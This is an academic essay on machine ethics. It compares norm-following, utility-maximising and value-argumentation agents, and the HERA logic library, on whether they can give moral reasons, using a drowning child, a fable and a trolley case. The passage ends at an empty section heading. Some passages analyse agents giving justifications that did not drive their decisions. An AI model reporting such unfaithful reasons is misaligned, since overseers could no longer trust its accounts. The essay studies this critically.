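# Whether rule-based and principle-based machine ethics can give reasons in terms of morally relevant features

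## What it means to give a moral reason

Machine ethics is the field that tries to build machines whose own decisions are morally acceptable. It draws on computer science and moral philosophy, and differs from the wider ethics of technology, which deals mostly with how people use machines. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, searched the literature and found 48 systems that researchers had built or described in enough detail for others to build. According to Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Machine Ethics*, some projects try to tell ethical acts from unethical ones, some to choose the best act in a situation, and some to advise people or imitate their judgements.

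Much of the field's vocabulary comes from the philosopher James Moor, who sorted machines by how ethics enters into their operation. In Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time is an "ethical impact agent", meaning only that it has good or bad effects. A cash machine is an "implicit ethical agent" because its designers made sure that it pays out the right amount, but its program contains no principle of honesty. An "explicit ethical agent" contains general principles or rules of conduct, applies them to its situation, and can work out a reasonable resolution when they conflict. "Full ethical agents" also have consciousness, intentionality and free will, and normal adult humans are the prime example. Moor recommended that the field aim for explicit agents, and these still interest Zhong and colleagues most.

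Rule-based explicit agents, also called policy-driven, follow a set of rules or a code that someone adopted for their domain. Zhong and colleagues list projects that use the Highway Code, the Rules of the Air and military rules of engagement. Principle-based or theory-driven agents derive their verdicts from a general moral theory, such as utilitarianism or Kant's theory. Utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one that produces the greatest net well-being for everyone. Kant held that people may act only on maxims that they could also will as universal laws. The labels are not standard. Zhong and colleagues put Kant's principle and the Highway Code together under "rule-based" and utilitarianism under another heading. Here it is more useful to separate systems by whether their verdicts rest on an adopted code or on a theory, because that affects what they can most easily report as a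 reason. A rule-based system can most easily report that a certain rule required the act, and a utilitarian system can most easily report that the act scored highest. Either report may be true, but a person who had just pulled someone out of the water would be unlikely to give either as their reason.

### A promise and a drowning child

Suppose you have promised to meet a friend for dinner. On the way you pass a drowning child, and if you stop to help you will miss the dinner. The drowning child comes from a 1972 article by the philosopher Peter Singer, and Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) use the case in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* to distinguish two sorts of moral judgement.

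An overall judgement is the final assessment of a situation, based on all its morally relevant features. Overall, morality requires you to save the child, and going to dinner instead would be wrong. A contributory judgement feeds into that assessment without settling it alone. The child's mortal danger is a reason to stop, and your promise is a reason to go on to the restaurant. As Knoks and Slavkovik point out, the promise does not disappear once you decide to stop. It explains why you feel that you owe your friend an apology, even though you did the right thing.

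Judgements about reasons also differ from judgements about rightness because reasons vary in strength, whereas an act is either right or not right. A machine that reports only its verdict therefore leaves out whether the case was close. The verdict "Save the child" is the same whether the alternative was going to a dinner or saving a second child further along the bank.

Only some facts about the scene are reasons. Knoks and Slavkovik give the example of someone choosing between a plane ticket and a donation to Doctors Without Borders. It is morally relevant that people are dying and need a doctor, but not that the doctors are on average 179 cm tall and have brown eyes. On the way to dinner, the child's danger and the promise are relevant, but the colour of the child's coat is not. Some relevant features are also salient, meaning that they stand out in the particular case as mattering to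 what you should do. The danger is salient here, while the promise is relevant but most people would find it odd for a passer-by to think of it first.

Whether a type of fact is morally relevant seems to depend on the situation, so a programmer probably can't list all the relevant types in advance. A rescuer's height has no moral bearing on most decisions, but it matters if a child is drowning in water deeper than the rescuer is tall. Utilitarians and Kantians can agree that the child's danger counts as a reason while disagreeing about why it does.

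### Explaining and justifying

Someone who asks a machine why it acted may want an explanation or a justification. Knoks and Slavkovik quote a 2017 survey in which Or Biran and Courtenay Cotton distinguish an explanation, which describes how a system reached its decision, from a justification, which describes why the decision was a good one and "may or may not do so by explaining how it was made".

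A person can give a causal explanation of an action without justifying it, and vice versa. Suppose a robot rescues a child. An engineer could trace every step from the camera image through the detection software to the motors without addressing whether the rescue was good. A bystander who knows nothing about robots could justify the rescue by saying that the child was in danger.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes normative reasons, which favour an act, from motivating reasons, which are the considerations someone acts on, and explanatory reasons, which only explain what the person did. Shakespeare's Othello kills Desdemona because he thinks she has been unfaithful. Her supposed infidelity is his motivating reason, and the fact that he believes in it explains the killing. Nothing favours the killing, since she has been faithful, and infidelity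 would hardly favour murder anyway. Similarly, if the rescue robot dives for a floating doll, its motivating reason is that a child is in danger and a misreading of the camera image explains the dive, but there is nobody to save. So even an honest account of why a person or machine acted may not show that there was good reason to act.

In ordinary life people expect one and the same consideration to do several jobs. Whiting (2022), in *The Range of Reasons*, has the example of Carlita, who sees clouds gathering. The clouds may figure in her thinking about whether to take shelter, and they may be what moves her to do it. She can mention them if someone asks her to defend the decision, and a friend can mention them as advice. They may also make it the case that she ought to take shelter. Knoks and Slavkovik group Whiting's uses of reasons into three roles:

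- Explaining: the child's danger explains why you ought to stop.
- Justifying: you can cite the danger to your friend afterwards in defence of having missed dinner.
- Guiding: another passer-by can point to the child to make you stop, or the danger can figure in your own reasoning.

"Explaining" has a special sense in this list. The danger explains why you ought to stop, whereas an engineer's account explains how a decision came about. Whiting also takes seriously the objection that no single kind of thing fills all these roles, since the considerations that justify an act may not be the ones that moved the agent. This worry is a practical one for machines, because a developer can easily attach a module that produces good justifications to a system that makes its decisions by some other process.

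### Why people ask machines for reasons

Trust is the motive that surveys of the field mention most readily. Zhong and colleagues worry that frightening stories about AI damage public confidence. They hope work on machine ethics can help maintain that confidence, but they don't measure whether it does. Knoks and Slavkovik add that people hold machines to a higher standard here than they hold each other. If someone serves you a vegan lunch and says "I thought it was the right thing to do", you will probably accept that explanation, but you would be less ready to accept it from a machine.

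Moor suggested judging a robot's ethical competence by asking for its justifications and seeing whether they are as persuasive as those of good human decision-makers. He thought this would probably be more credible than comparing the robot's decisions with human ones, because humans often disagree about ethics, so a mismatch proves little. Persuasiveness is a risky measure, though, because a system that is good at producing arguments can do well on it even if those arguments had nothing to do with what it did.

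People also want to contest decisions. Aijaz (2026), in *Contesting Artificial Moral Agents*, gives five grounds for challenging a machine's moral decision. The machine may have violated a sound ethical standard, it may have relied on false, incomplete or irrelevant facts, or it may be unable to explain its decision. The decision may also turn out badly in practice even though the machine's information was correct, or people may have no way to give feedback, intervene and override the machine. The factual ground most clearly shows why the form of an answer matters. Anyone who was there can dispute the robot's report that a child was drowning by replying that it was a doll, but if the robot reports only that rule 3 applied, they first have to find out what rule 3 is about.

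*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) distinguishes justifying the use of a model for everyone it may affect from contesting one of its decisions. "Justifying" has a broader sense here than above, where it concerns single decisions. A person who contests a decision about them bears the burden of proof and has to detect the error. They need to know which facts about their case the decision depended on, and evidence that the system is reliable on average does not supply this. Aijaz concedes that there are limits to what contesting a decision can achieve. In warfare or health care there is often no time for it, and a system may make millions of small decisions before anybody objects.

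In such cases, people can still correct the agent for next time. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes an agent that has one reason to rescue a drowning person and another to avoid pushing anyone off a bridge. If the agent wrongly prioritizes the second reason, a human who can see both reasons and their order can correct the order. Someone who sees only that the agent stayed on the bridge can object to the outcome, but has to guess whether it failed to notice the drowning person or ranked the rescue too low.

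### Four tests for an answer

These uses suggest the four tests below, which a machine's answer must pass to count as giving a moral reason. Each test is based on one of these works, though none of the works proposes the four as a set.

The first requirement is that the answer cite a feature of the situation and not merely repeat the verdict, the rule or a score. Knoks and Slavkovik support this in their discussion of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most numerical reward. They regard "it maximized the reward" as an uninformative thing for such an agent to report, and they hold that overall verdicts should be explained in terms of contributory reasons. "It was the right thing to do" fails for the same reason. "Rule 3 required it" also fails, but the rule may contain the relevant feature. If rule 3 is "rescue anyone who is drowning",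 the machine can meet the requirement by reporting that someone was drowning. The robot that dived for a doll fails because it cites a feature the situation did not have, though other people can catch this error. Words such as "cruel", which both describe and evaluate, are hard to classify because they fall between naming a feature and repeating a verdict.

An answer that has content must also pass a second test, relevance, which requires that the feature count morally for or against the act. In Knoks and Slavkovik's example, a person who donates because most doctors have brown eyes does what the situation calls for, but for a morally irrelevant reason. A machine could make a similar mistake. If most of the drowning children in a robot's training images wore red, the robot might learn to dive for red coats, and it would save many children by responding to a color that has no moral significance.

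Faithfulness, the third test, requires that the cited feature made a difference to the decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a finance minister who has a good reason to tax sugary drinks, because the tax will reduce child obesity, but who introduces it to benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. If she cites obesity in public, she names a real and relevant feature of the tax, but it is not why she acted. An agent can be aware of a good reason without acting on it. Someone may see two reasons for vacuuming early in the morning, that there will be no time later and that it will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour, and act on only one of them.

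We can test whether a feature mattered to a machine's decision by changing the feature and running the decision again. If a robot stops for a child, for example, we can remove the child from the scene and see whether the robot still stops. But with two children in the water, the robot would stop even if one of them were safe, and it would be wrong to conclude that neither child mattered. Changing a feature that mattered must change something in the robot's weighing, but it may not change the final choice.

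The last test is balance, which requires the answer to say what counted on the other side and why it was outweighed. The broken promise and the apology already provide one ground for this test. The philosopher John Broome's account, as summarised in the encyclopedia, provides another. Broome defines a reason as a consideration that plays the "for" part in a "weighing explanation", which explains what someone ought to do by appealing to considerations for or against the act. An answer that leaves out the "against" part gives only half of such an explanation. The encyclopedia also notes that a consideration against an act can still guide people who do the act, provided they gave that consideration some weight.

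An explanation of why one moral consideration lost to another need not involve adding up weights. Some philosophers hold that certain moral reasons silence competing reasons rather than outweigh them, so that a promise of dinner would have no force at all when a child is drowning. An explanation in those terms would also count as giving a moral reason. A fixed ranking of values is less satisfactory. Knoks and Slavkovik object to a system that orders its values once for all situations, because a promise and a child's welfare might change places in another case. For example, the child might have a grazed knee, and you might have promised to bring your friend insulin. "Welfare ranks above promises" would give the wrong result there, and even in the drowning case it doesn't explain why this danger took priority over this promise.

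Here is how the tests sort some answers a robot might give after the rescue. A dash means the answer names no feature to test.

| Answer, and what really drove the decision | Content | Relevance | Faithfulness | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Rule 3 required it." | fails | – | – | fails |
| "Saving the child scored 97 and dinner scored 4." | fails | – | – | fails |
| "The child had a red coat." (The coat drove it.) | passes | fails | passes | fails |
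| "The child was drowning." (The coat drove it.) | passes | passes | fails | fails |
| "The child was drowning." (The danger drove it.) | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| "The child was drowning. I had promised to be at dinner, but I can make up for a missed dinner and nobody can undo a death." (Both considerations played their part.) | passes | passes | passes | passes |

The fourth and fifth answers have the same wording, so a reader can't tell them apart without access to the system, or at least the chance to run it again on altered cases.

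An answer can pass all four tests even when the decision it explains is terrible. A robot might register the child's danger, weigh it against the promise, find the promise heavier and go to dinner, and it could report all of this truthfully. The tests establish whether a machine has given its reasons in terms of morally relevant features, not whether those reasons justify the act. For the reasons to justify the act, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* also requires that they be comprehensive and have a plausible order of priority. This robot's order of priority is clearly implausible, but its answer at least shows its owner what to change.

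## Three agents in the fable of the ant and the grasshopper

A rescue robot can truthfully cite the child's danger only if the danger played some part in its choice, which depends on how the robot was built. In *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems* (2019), the computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon compared three designs by placing them in the same fable. His agents are meant only to behave as an ethical person would, so the designer does the moral thinking by choosing the rules, the utility function or the virtues. The agents differ in how much of that thinking they still contain when they act.

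In summer each agent can work or play. Work is unpleasant, but it produces more food than the worker needs. Play is pleasant, but a player reaches winter with nothing and has to ask a worker for food. The worker can give the surplus away or feast on it, and a player who gets nothing dies. Food doesn't keep through the next summer, so hoarding it is pointless. In Aesop's fable the ant works, the grasshopper plays, and the ant lets her starve. In the biblical parable of the Prodigal Son, a father in the ant's position feeds the son who wasted his time.

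Bench-Capon's two moral questions are whether an agent should work or play in summer and whether, in winter, a worker should feed someone who played. He draws the possibilities as a state transition diagram. Each state records who is alive, how much food they have and what season it is, and arrows labelled with actions lead from one state to the next.

### Deleting the forbidden moves

The designer of a norm-follower works out the rules in advance. If everyone plays, the community starves, so the designer forbids play. Other agents may play anyway, so the ant also needs a rule about whether to feed them in winter. Bench-Capon cites simulations in which norms collapsed when nobody punished violations, and for that reason the designer also forbids feeding them.

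The simplest way to enforce these rules is to delete the arrows for playing and for giving. The ant can then only work in summer and only feast in winter. Programmers use this method in "electronic institutions", such as an early one based on Barcelona's fish market. Any software agent may join, but once inside it can choose only legal moves. *Normative System Games* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2007) likewise defines a whole system of norms as a subset of such a diagram.

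Such an ant never breaks a rule, but Bench-Capon points out that it "will not even have a record of the rules it is following", so it could not even report that it obeyed them. If someone asks why it let the grasshopper starve, it can report that feasting was the only move available. Her idleness was the designer's reason for removing the other move, but the designer applied that reason before the ant met her, so the ant cannot give it.

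The diagram also does not distinguish a grasshopper who sang all summer from one who was ill or one who had agreed with the ant to take turns working, and the ant refuses all of them. Bench-Capon would like the rules to allow for such exceptions, but the designer has to foresee each one and add it to the description of the states.

### Searching for the best outcome

A utility-maximiser keeps all the arrows. It uses a function to score outcomes and searches ahead along the arrows for the best score, much as a chess program does.

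The designer still has to decide what to score. Bench-Capon concedes that if only pleasure counts, a community might prefer a short and merry life to a long dull one. He therefore turns to the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, in which people should satisfy their more basic needs first. Food is at the most basic level, feasting with others at the third and solitary play at the fifth, or at best the fourth. On this ordering, an agent should work in the summer rather than play.

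In winter the hierarchy seems to favour feeding the grasshopper, because its need for food is more basic than the ant's need for company. But feeding idlers encourages idleness, so over several years a policy of refusing may do more good. Forgiving a first offence may do even more good, since it gives the ant and the grasshopper a chance to settle into taking turns.

Afterwards this ant can cite its diagram, scoring function and search, and others can check all of them. But a total doesn't show what went into it. Suppose the function gives 10 points for the grasshopper's life, 8 for discouraging idleness and 3 for the ant's feast. Refusing scores 11 and giving scores 10. If the ant reports only those totals, nobody can tell that it would have saved the grasshopper if the feast hadn't counted.

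### Weighing arguments

Bench-Capon's third agent follows virtue ethics, which judges acts by the virtues and vices they show. He found few if any existing systems of this kind, so he proposed one. An agent is selfish if it puts its own less basic need above someone else's more basic one, and altruistic if it puts the other's more basic need first. Giving up a more basic need to meet someone else's less basic one is a sacrifice, which nobody has a duty to make. On this view, playing in summer is either imprudent, because it risks death, or selfish, because it relies on a worker giving up the feast. In winter, refusing an idler shows justice and feeding her once shows tolerance, but refusing a partner in a turn-taking agreement would break a promise.

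The design grew out of *Addressing Moral Problems Through Practical Reasoning* (Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2008), which treated moral reasoning as working out what to do in a particular situation, with general norms perhaps emerging from it. The agent does this by building arguments from its diagram. *Arguments as a New Perspective on Character Motive in Stories* (Bex, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2014) gives the pattern for these arguments: in these circumstances I should perform this action, which will lead to new circumstances, which will promote this value. For instance, the grasshopper has no food, so I should give her some, and then she will survive, which promotes life. An argument against an action names a value that the action would demote.

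The agent then has to choose between arguments that conflict. Bench-Capon, in *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2002), defined a structure for this with five parts:

- a set of arguments
- a list of which arguments attack which
- a set of values
- an assignment of one value to each argument
- a ranking of the values.

An attack succeeds, and the attacker defeats its target, unless the attacked argument's value ranks higher than the attacker's. An attack between two arguments with the same value therefore always succeeds.

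The agent looks for a set of arguments that it can accept together. No member may defeat another, and if an outside argument defeats a member, some member must defeat that argument. The set must also be maximal, meaning that no further arguments can be added without breaking these conditions. If no cycle of attacks consists entirely of arguments with the same value, each ranking of the values yields exactly one such set. To find it, the agent accepts every argument that nothing defeats, rejects the arguments that these defeat, and repeats with what is left.

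Three arguments, adapted from Bex and colleagues' longer list, are enough to work out the ant's winter decision:

- *Refuse*: she chose to play, so turning her away is just. (Justice)
- *Give*: she will live if I feed her. (Life)
- *Keep*: giving would use up my own stock. (Wealth)

*Refuse* and *Give* attack each other, and so do *Keep* and *Give*. Suppose the ant ranks justice first, then life, then wealth. *Give*'s attack on *Refuse* fails because justice ranks above life, so the ant accepts *Refuse*, which defeats *Give*. *Give* would have defeated *Keep*, since life ranks above wealth, but *Give* is itself defeated. The ant therefore accepts *Keep* as well and turns the grasshopper away.

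An ant that ranks wealth first, then life, then justice accepts *Refuse* and *Keep*, as the other ant does, but through different reasoning. For this ant, *Keep* defeats *Give*, which would otherwise have defeated *Refuse*. To tell the two ants apart, we have to remove an argument and run the decision again.

| Ranking | Accepted arguments | Decision | Decision without *Refuse* | Decision without *Keep* |
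|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justice, life, wealth | *Refuse*, *Keep* | lets her starve | feeds her | lets her starve |
| Wealth, life, justice | *Refuse*, *Keep* | lets her starve | lets her starve | feeds her |
| Life, justice, wealth | *Give* | feeds her | feeds her | feeds her |

The wealth-loving ant could truthfully report that it had accepted an argument from justice, although justice made no difference to what it did. Bex and colleagues notice the same possibility in the fable, writing that the ant is more likely to give justice as its reason because that is more socially acceptable, even if one suspects that wealth is the real motive. Here, at least, one can easily check the suspicion by reading the ranking.

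### A selfish draw

Bench-Capon illustrates the value of a readable ranking with a chess match. An agent can force a draw by repeating moves. If it avoids the repetition, it will lose against best play, though the opponent may make a mistake. The draw is sensible for the agent's own results, but its team needs a win.

A utility-maximiser whose designer thought only about single games will take the draw. Its defence is that it expected the opponent to find the best moves. Bench-Capon expects people to reject this, especially if the opponent is weak or short of time, and to say that the agent put its own record before the team. The defence seems even weaker than he suggests, because if the team needs a win, a draw helps it no more than a loss.

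A teammate can give the virtue agent the consideration it missed, as an argument against repeating moves. If the agent still takes the draw, it must have ranked its own record above the good of the team. Anyone who reads the ranking can see that this is selfish, whereas the same preference might be hard to find in a complicated scoring function.

The comparison is a little unfair, since only the virtue agent is told about the team. Without that information it would accept the draw too, and a designer could have given the utility-maximiser points for team results. Still, the virtue agent has the advantage of being able to consider arguments its designer never thought of. Bench-Capon imagines a grasshopper with a gun, like the bandits in the film *The Magnificent Seven*. She can tell the ant that it will die if it refuses her, and the ant can weigh that with its other arguments or decide that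 she is bluffing. An ant that relies on a diagram with no gun in it gets shot because it can't take the threat into account.

### Excuses and reasons

Bench-Capon thinks an ethical agent should be able to offer some kind of excuse when things go wrong. In his view, "I obeyed my rules" and "I maximised my expected utility" only explain what the agent did, whereas people commonly make and judge excuses in terms of preferences like the virtue agent's. He is right that obedience can be a bad defence, and he gives the examples of companies that avoid tax legally and a motorist who fails to swerve around a pedestrian because the law forbids driving on the wrong side of the road.

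But he uses "excuse" loosely. The philosopher J. L. Austin, whose lecture *A Plea for Excuses* Bench-Capon cites, distinguished justifying an act, by denying that it was wrong, from excusing it, by denying that the agent was responsible. In Austin's sense, the norm-follower has the best excuse of the three agents, even though it had no reason to let the grasshopper starve. Its designer had removed the option of feeding her, so any blame belongs to the designer.

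The utility-maximiser can sometimes excuse itself too. If it turns away a grasshopper who was ill all summer, it can point out that its diagram had no entry for illness. Bench-Capon says that consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, may find an act with unforeseen bad results wrong but excusable. The virtue agent's "I put justice above her life" is instead an attempt at justification, and "I put my record above the team" is closer to an admission of fault.

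So Bench-Capon's claim is wrong if he means excuses in the strict sense, but the two short answers are still flawed, because each is true whatever the agent does. An ant that maximises expected utility does so whether it feeds the grasshopper or lets her starve, so saying that it does gives her nothing to dispute. She could dispute "You chose to play" by replying that she was ill.

### Giving a rule-follower something to say

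The agent with deleted moves cannot explain its choices, but other rule-following agents could. Bench-Capon acknowledges that a designer can add an explanation facility, and cites work by Liao, Oren and colleagues (2016). *Prioritized Norms and Defaults in Formal Argumentation* turns ranked norms into arguments, drawing on prioritised default logic, a logic for ranked rules that have exceptions.

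Their main example is about a party. Your mother says that if you drink you mustn't drive. Your best friend says that if you go to the party you'll drive everyone. An acquaintance says that if you go you should have a drink. Your mother ranks highest and the acquaintance lowest. One argument says that if you go to the party you'll drink, and so you mustn't drive. Another says that if you go you'll drive. Which argument wins depends on how you compare chains of rules. If you compare their last rules, your mother's rule outranks your friend's and you don't drive. If you compare their weakest rules, the first argument loses because it relies on the acquaintance's rule, and you drink and drive. A third method has you drive without drinking. Liao and colleagues show how to reproduce all three results with arguments, and *Weakest Link, Prioritized Default Logic and Principles in Argumentation*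 (2025), by Pardo, Yu and colleagues, continues this line of work.

Besides citing the rule that required its action, an agent of this kind can report that you had been drinking, because that fact is the condition of your mother's rule. It can also name your friend's request as the opposing consideration. But it can explain why the rule overrode the request only by saying that your mother outranks your friend, and the system doesn't represent the danger of drunk driving.

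Bench-Capon replies that such explanations are not intrinsic to a rule-following agent. The reply is good if the designer adds the arguments to an agent after removing its forbidden moves, because the arguments then play no part in the choice. If the agent uses the arguments to choose, it works much like the virtue agent, with ranked rules in place of ranked values. The ethical theory therefore seems to matter less than whether the agent keeps its considerations separate and uses them to decide.

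### Where the ranking comes from

Bench-Capon notes that the designer also supplies the virtue agent's virtues and their order of priority. If the grasshopper asks why justice ranks above her life, the ant can't explain the ranking any more than the norm-follower could explain why it had no option to feed her.

Some conclusions don't depend on the ranking. Bench-Capon (2002) discusses Hal, a diabetic who accidentally loses his insulin and, before he collapses, takes some from the house of Carla, who is also diabetic. Six arguments, each labelled "life" or "property", bear on whether he may do this and whether he owes her anything. The argument that he must compensate Carla holds whichever value ranks first. Even someone who cares only about lives must consider Carla's, since she may need the insulin herself.

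If Carla is a pharmacist and not a diabetic, that argument about her life no longer applies. The answer then depends on the ranking, and someone who puts life first can conclude that Hal may take the insulin without compensating her. A designer who can't defend a ranking may therefore still get a defensible answer, but only by including the right arguments.

### The three agents and the four tests

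The norm-follower fails the content test because its reason, "Feasting was the only move I had", is true but cites nothing about the grasshopper. The utility-maximiser passes if it reports what the points were for, but not if it reports only 11 points against 10. "I preferred justice" isn't enough for the virtue agent, because justice is a value and not a fact about the case. The full argument does include the facts that the grasshopper chose to play, has no food and will die without it. But the agent can compute its choice from the attacks, value labels and ranking alone, so a designer could easily discard those facts once the arguments are built.

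The designer decides what counts as relevant in both of these agents. Bench-Capon expects people to check whether a scoring function is ethically acceptable, and they could check a list of values in the same way. But neither design prevents a designer from including something with no moral importance.

The utility-maximiser and the virtue agent can both report their reasons faithfully. If the utility-maximiser breaks down its total utility, it reports exactly what produced the decision. The virtue agent has to be more careful, as the wealth-loving ant shows. It should cite an accepted argument as its reason only after checking what that argument contributed to the decision.

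The virtue agent has more difficulty explaining how it balanced the considerations. It can report that the grasshopper's life counted in favour of feeding her and that life ranked below justice, but its ranking takes no account of amounts. Once it accepts that refusing is just, justice outranks life whether she idled for a whole summer or for one afternoon, so Knoks and Slavkovik's objection to fixed rankings applies to it. The utility-maximiser can give the afternoon fewer points, and in that respect it can better explain why one consideration outweighed another. Bench-Capon thinks it may be best to forgive a first offence and punish a third. For the virtue agent to do this, the designer has to record the grasshopper's past behaviour in the states, so that the agent has different arguments to weigh each time.

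## HERA: extracting reasons from a formal principle

General moral principles don't describe particular cases, so a robot that judges by one needs a way to apply it to the facts. HERA (Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agents) is a software library that does this with logic. It represents a moral principle as a formula and the situation as a small causal model, then checks whether the formula is true in the model. If it is, the act is permissible.

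Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017), in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, gave the library several principles, including utilitarianism and the principle of double effect, which allows harm as a side effect of a good act but not as a means to it. They thought that a robot could hesitate and ask a human when its principles gave different verdicts. Their prototype, IMMANUEL, could explain its verdicts, but only by filling in sentence patterns from a database. In one of their cases, a care robot lies to an old man by telling him that it will go to the junkyard unless he exercises. IMMANUEL objected that such a lie "would mean to utilize a bad means", but did not say that the bad means is the man's false belief.

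*Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles* (Lindner and Möllney, 2019) added a procedure that computes the reasons for a verdict from the same formula that produced it.

### One person on each track

A runaway trolley is about to kill person 1. A bystander can pull a lever to divert it onto another track, where it will kill person 2. The better-known version has five people on the first track, but this one has one person on each, so counting lives doesn't favor either choice.

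HERA represents this as a "causal agency model", which has the following parts.

| Part of the model | In the example |
|---|---|
| Actions | *pull*, *refrain* |
| Consequences | *dead1* (person 1 dies), *dead2* (person 2 dies) |
| Causal equations | *dead1* is true if *pull* is false; *dead2* is true if *pull* is true |
| Intentions | Someone who pulls intends to pull and to save person 1. Someone who refrains intends only to refrain. |
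| Utilities | −1 for each death, +1 for each survival, 0 for each action |
| Options | The bystander performs exactly one of the two actions |

In HERA, an act causes an outcome if both occur and the outcome would not have occurred without the act. To test this, HERA switches the act off and recomputes the equations. Without the pull, person 2 lives, so pulling causes person 2's death. *Refrain* appears in none of the equations, so switching it off changes nothing, and refraining therefore never causes anything. Lindner and Möllney built the model this way to separate causing a death from letting it happen.

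The principles are formulas about these models. *Bad(p)* means that p has negative utility. (The paper prints the inequality the wrong way round, but its examples only work with utility below zero.) *Causes(p, q)* means that p causes q, and ¬ means "not". Lindner and Möllney work through two principles:

- Deontological: an act is permissible if and only if ¬*Bad(act)*.
- Do-no-harm: an act is permissible if and only if, for every consequence c, *Bad(c)* implies ¬*Causes(act, c)*.

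Both actions have utility 0, so the deontological principle permits both. The do-no-harm principle forbids pulling, which causes person 2's death, and permits refraining, which causes nothing.

Many textbooks report that deontology forbids pulling the lever. Lindner and Möllney point out that a modeller can get that result by giving the pull itself a negative utility, on the view that pulling the lever and killing the person are the same act. The verdict therefore depends on both the principle and how the modeller describes the case.

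### From the formula to a reason

The program could justify refraining by reciting the whole do-no-harm formula. It has four conditions, one for each death and each survival, and it would only get longer in a bigger model. Two of the conditions hold automatically. If the bystander refrains, person 1 doesn't survive and person 2 doesn't die, and nothing can cause an event that doesn't happen. That leaves:

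(¬*Bad(dead1)* or ¬*Causes(refrain, dead1)*) and (¬*Bad(*¬*dead2)* or ¬*Causes(refrain,* ¬*dead2)*)

In words, person 1's death must be either not bad or not something that refraining causes, and the same goes for person 2's survival.

Lindner and Möllney define a sufficient reason as a combination of statements that is true in the situation, guarantees the verdict, and stops guaranteeing it if any statement is removed. Logicians call a minimal combination that guarantees a formula a "prime implicant". Choosing one statement from each bracket gives the prime implicants here.

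| Prime implicant | In words | True here? |
|---|---|---|
| ¬*Causes(refrain, dead1)* and ¬*Causes(refrain,* ¬*dead2)* | Refraining causes neither person 1's death nor person 2's survival. | yes |
| ¬*Causes(refrain, dead1)* and ¬*Bad(*¬*dead2)* | Refraining doesn't cause person 1's death, and person 2's survival isn't bad. | yes |
| ¬*Bad(dead1)* and ¬*Causes(refrain,* ¬*dead2)* | Person 1's death isn't bad, and refraining doesn't cause person 2's survival. | no |
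| ¬*Bad(dead1)* and ¬*Bad(*¬*dead2)* | Neither person 1's death nor person 2's survival is bad. | no |

HERA turns the two true ones into sentences that are logically sound but rather strange. Half of one sentence fails the relevance test because it counts the fact that refraining doesn't bring about person 2's survival as part of the case for refraining, as though saving someone would have counted against it.

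A necessary reason is a minimal statement that must be true for the verdict to stand. Logicians call this a "prime implicate" of the formula, and in this example the two brackets are the prime implicates. The first bracket would overturn the verdict if person 1's death were bad and refraining caused it. The death is already bad, so HERA drops that condition and reports that refraining must not cause person 1's death. The second bracket would overturn the verdict if person 2's survival were bad and refraining caused it. Neither condition is true, so HERA keeps both and reports that the survival must not be both bad and caused by refraining.

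Lindner and Möllney then look for necessary reasons that are also part of a sufficient reason. They take the idea from the philosopher J. L. Mackie, who held that what people cite as a cause is often an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient (an "INUS" condition). For each necessary reason, HERA checks whether all its statements appear together in one sufficient reason. No true sufficient reason contains both halves of the bracket about person 2, so this check removes the odd reason about survival. The remaining reason is that "refraining does not cause the death of person 1", which is much closer to one a person might give.

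To explain why an act is forbidden, the program negates the formula and repeats the procedure. For pulling the lever, it finds one true sufficient reason, that person 2's death is bad and pulling the lever causes it. Each half of this reason is necessary, because the verdict would change if the death weren't bad or if pulling the lever didn't cause it. HERA can therefore cite either half alone, and "pulling the lever causes the death of person 2" sounds natural as an explanation.

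The procedure is almost trivial under the deontological principle, because the formula for refraining is the single statement ¬*Bad(refrain)*, which is necessary and sufficient by itself. An INUS condition must be insufficient by itself, so this statement doesn't strictly qualify, but Lindner and Möllney relax the definition to include it. HERA then outputs: "Refraining is permissible (according to deontology), because refraining is not morally bad."

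### A reason can hold only what the principle mentions

The same algorithm produced one sentence that mentions a death, which is the salient feature of the case, and another that only repeats the verdict. In this version of deontology, "permissible" means "not morally bad", so someone who asks why refraining was permissible learns nothing about the case from the second sentence.

The difference comes from the predicates in the two principles. *Causes* takes a consequence as an argument, and the do-no-harm principle applies it to every consequence in the model, so facts about the people on the tracks can appear in the reasons. The deontological principle refers only to the act. Because the procedure selects statements already in the formula, even a better selection procedure could not extract a reason about those people from ¬*Bad(refrain)*.

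A modeller who wants the textbook verdict could assign pulling a utility of −1, but HERA would then report only that pulling is morally bad. The formula would not contain the modeller's reason for the −1, that pulling amounts to killing, just as the ant did not contain the designer's reason for deleting its moves.

Richer principles help. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018) extends HERA with predicates for treating someone as a means and as an end, so that a reason can at least refer to the person. Lindner and Möllney themselves doubt that principle-based reasons are always appropriate. They cite Michael Stocker's example of someone visiting a friend in hospital, who should explain the visit by saying that they care about the friend.

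The do-no-harm principle also leaves out relevant facts. The model includes the facts that pulling the lever causes person 1 to survive, that this survival is good and that the bystander intends it, but the principle uses none of them. HERA's explanation of why pulling is forbidden therefore gives no reason in favor of pulling, and it fails the balance test. Adding a sentence that claims HERA weighed person 1's life would make the explanation unfaithful. Without that addition, HERA is very good on faithfulness, because the reasons and the verdict come from the same formula.

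HERA's treatment of omissions makes some of its reasons less informative than they look. In every HERA model, refraining causes nothing. Suppose we model a passer-by and a drowning child in the same way as the trolley. The do-no-harm principle would permit the passer-by to walk on, and the program could report that refraining from a rescue doesn't cause the child's death. This reason mentions the death, but its claim about causation would be the same whoever was in the water and however easy the rescue was.

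### The modeller's share

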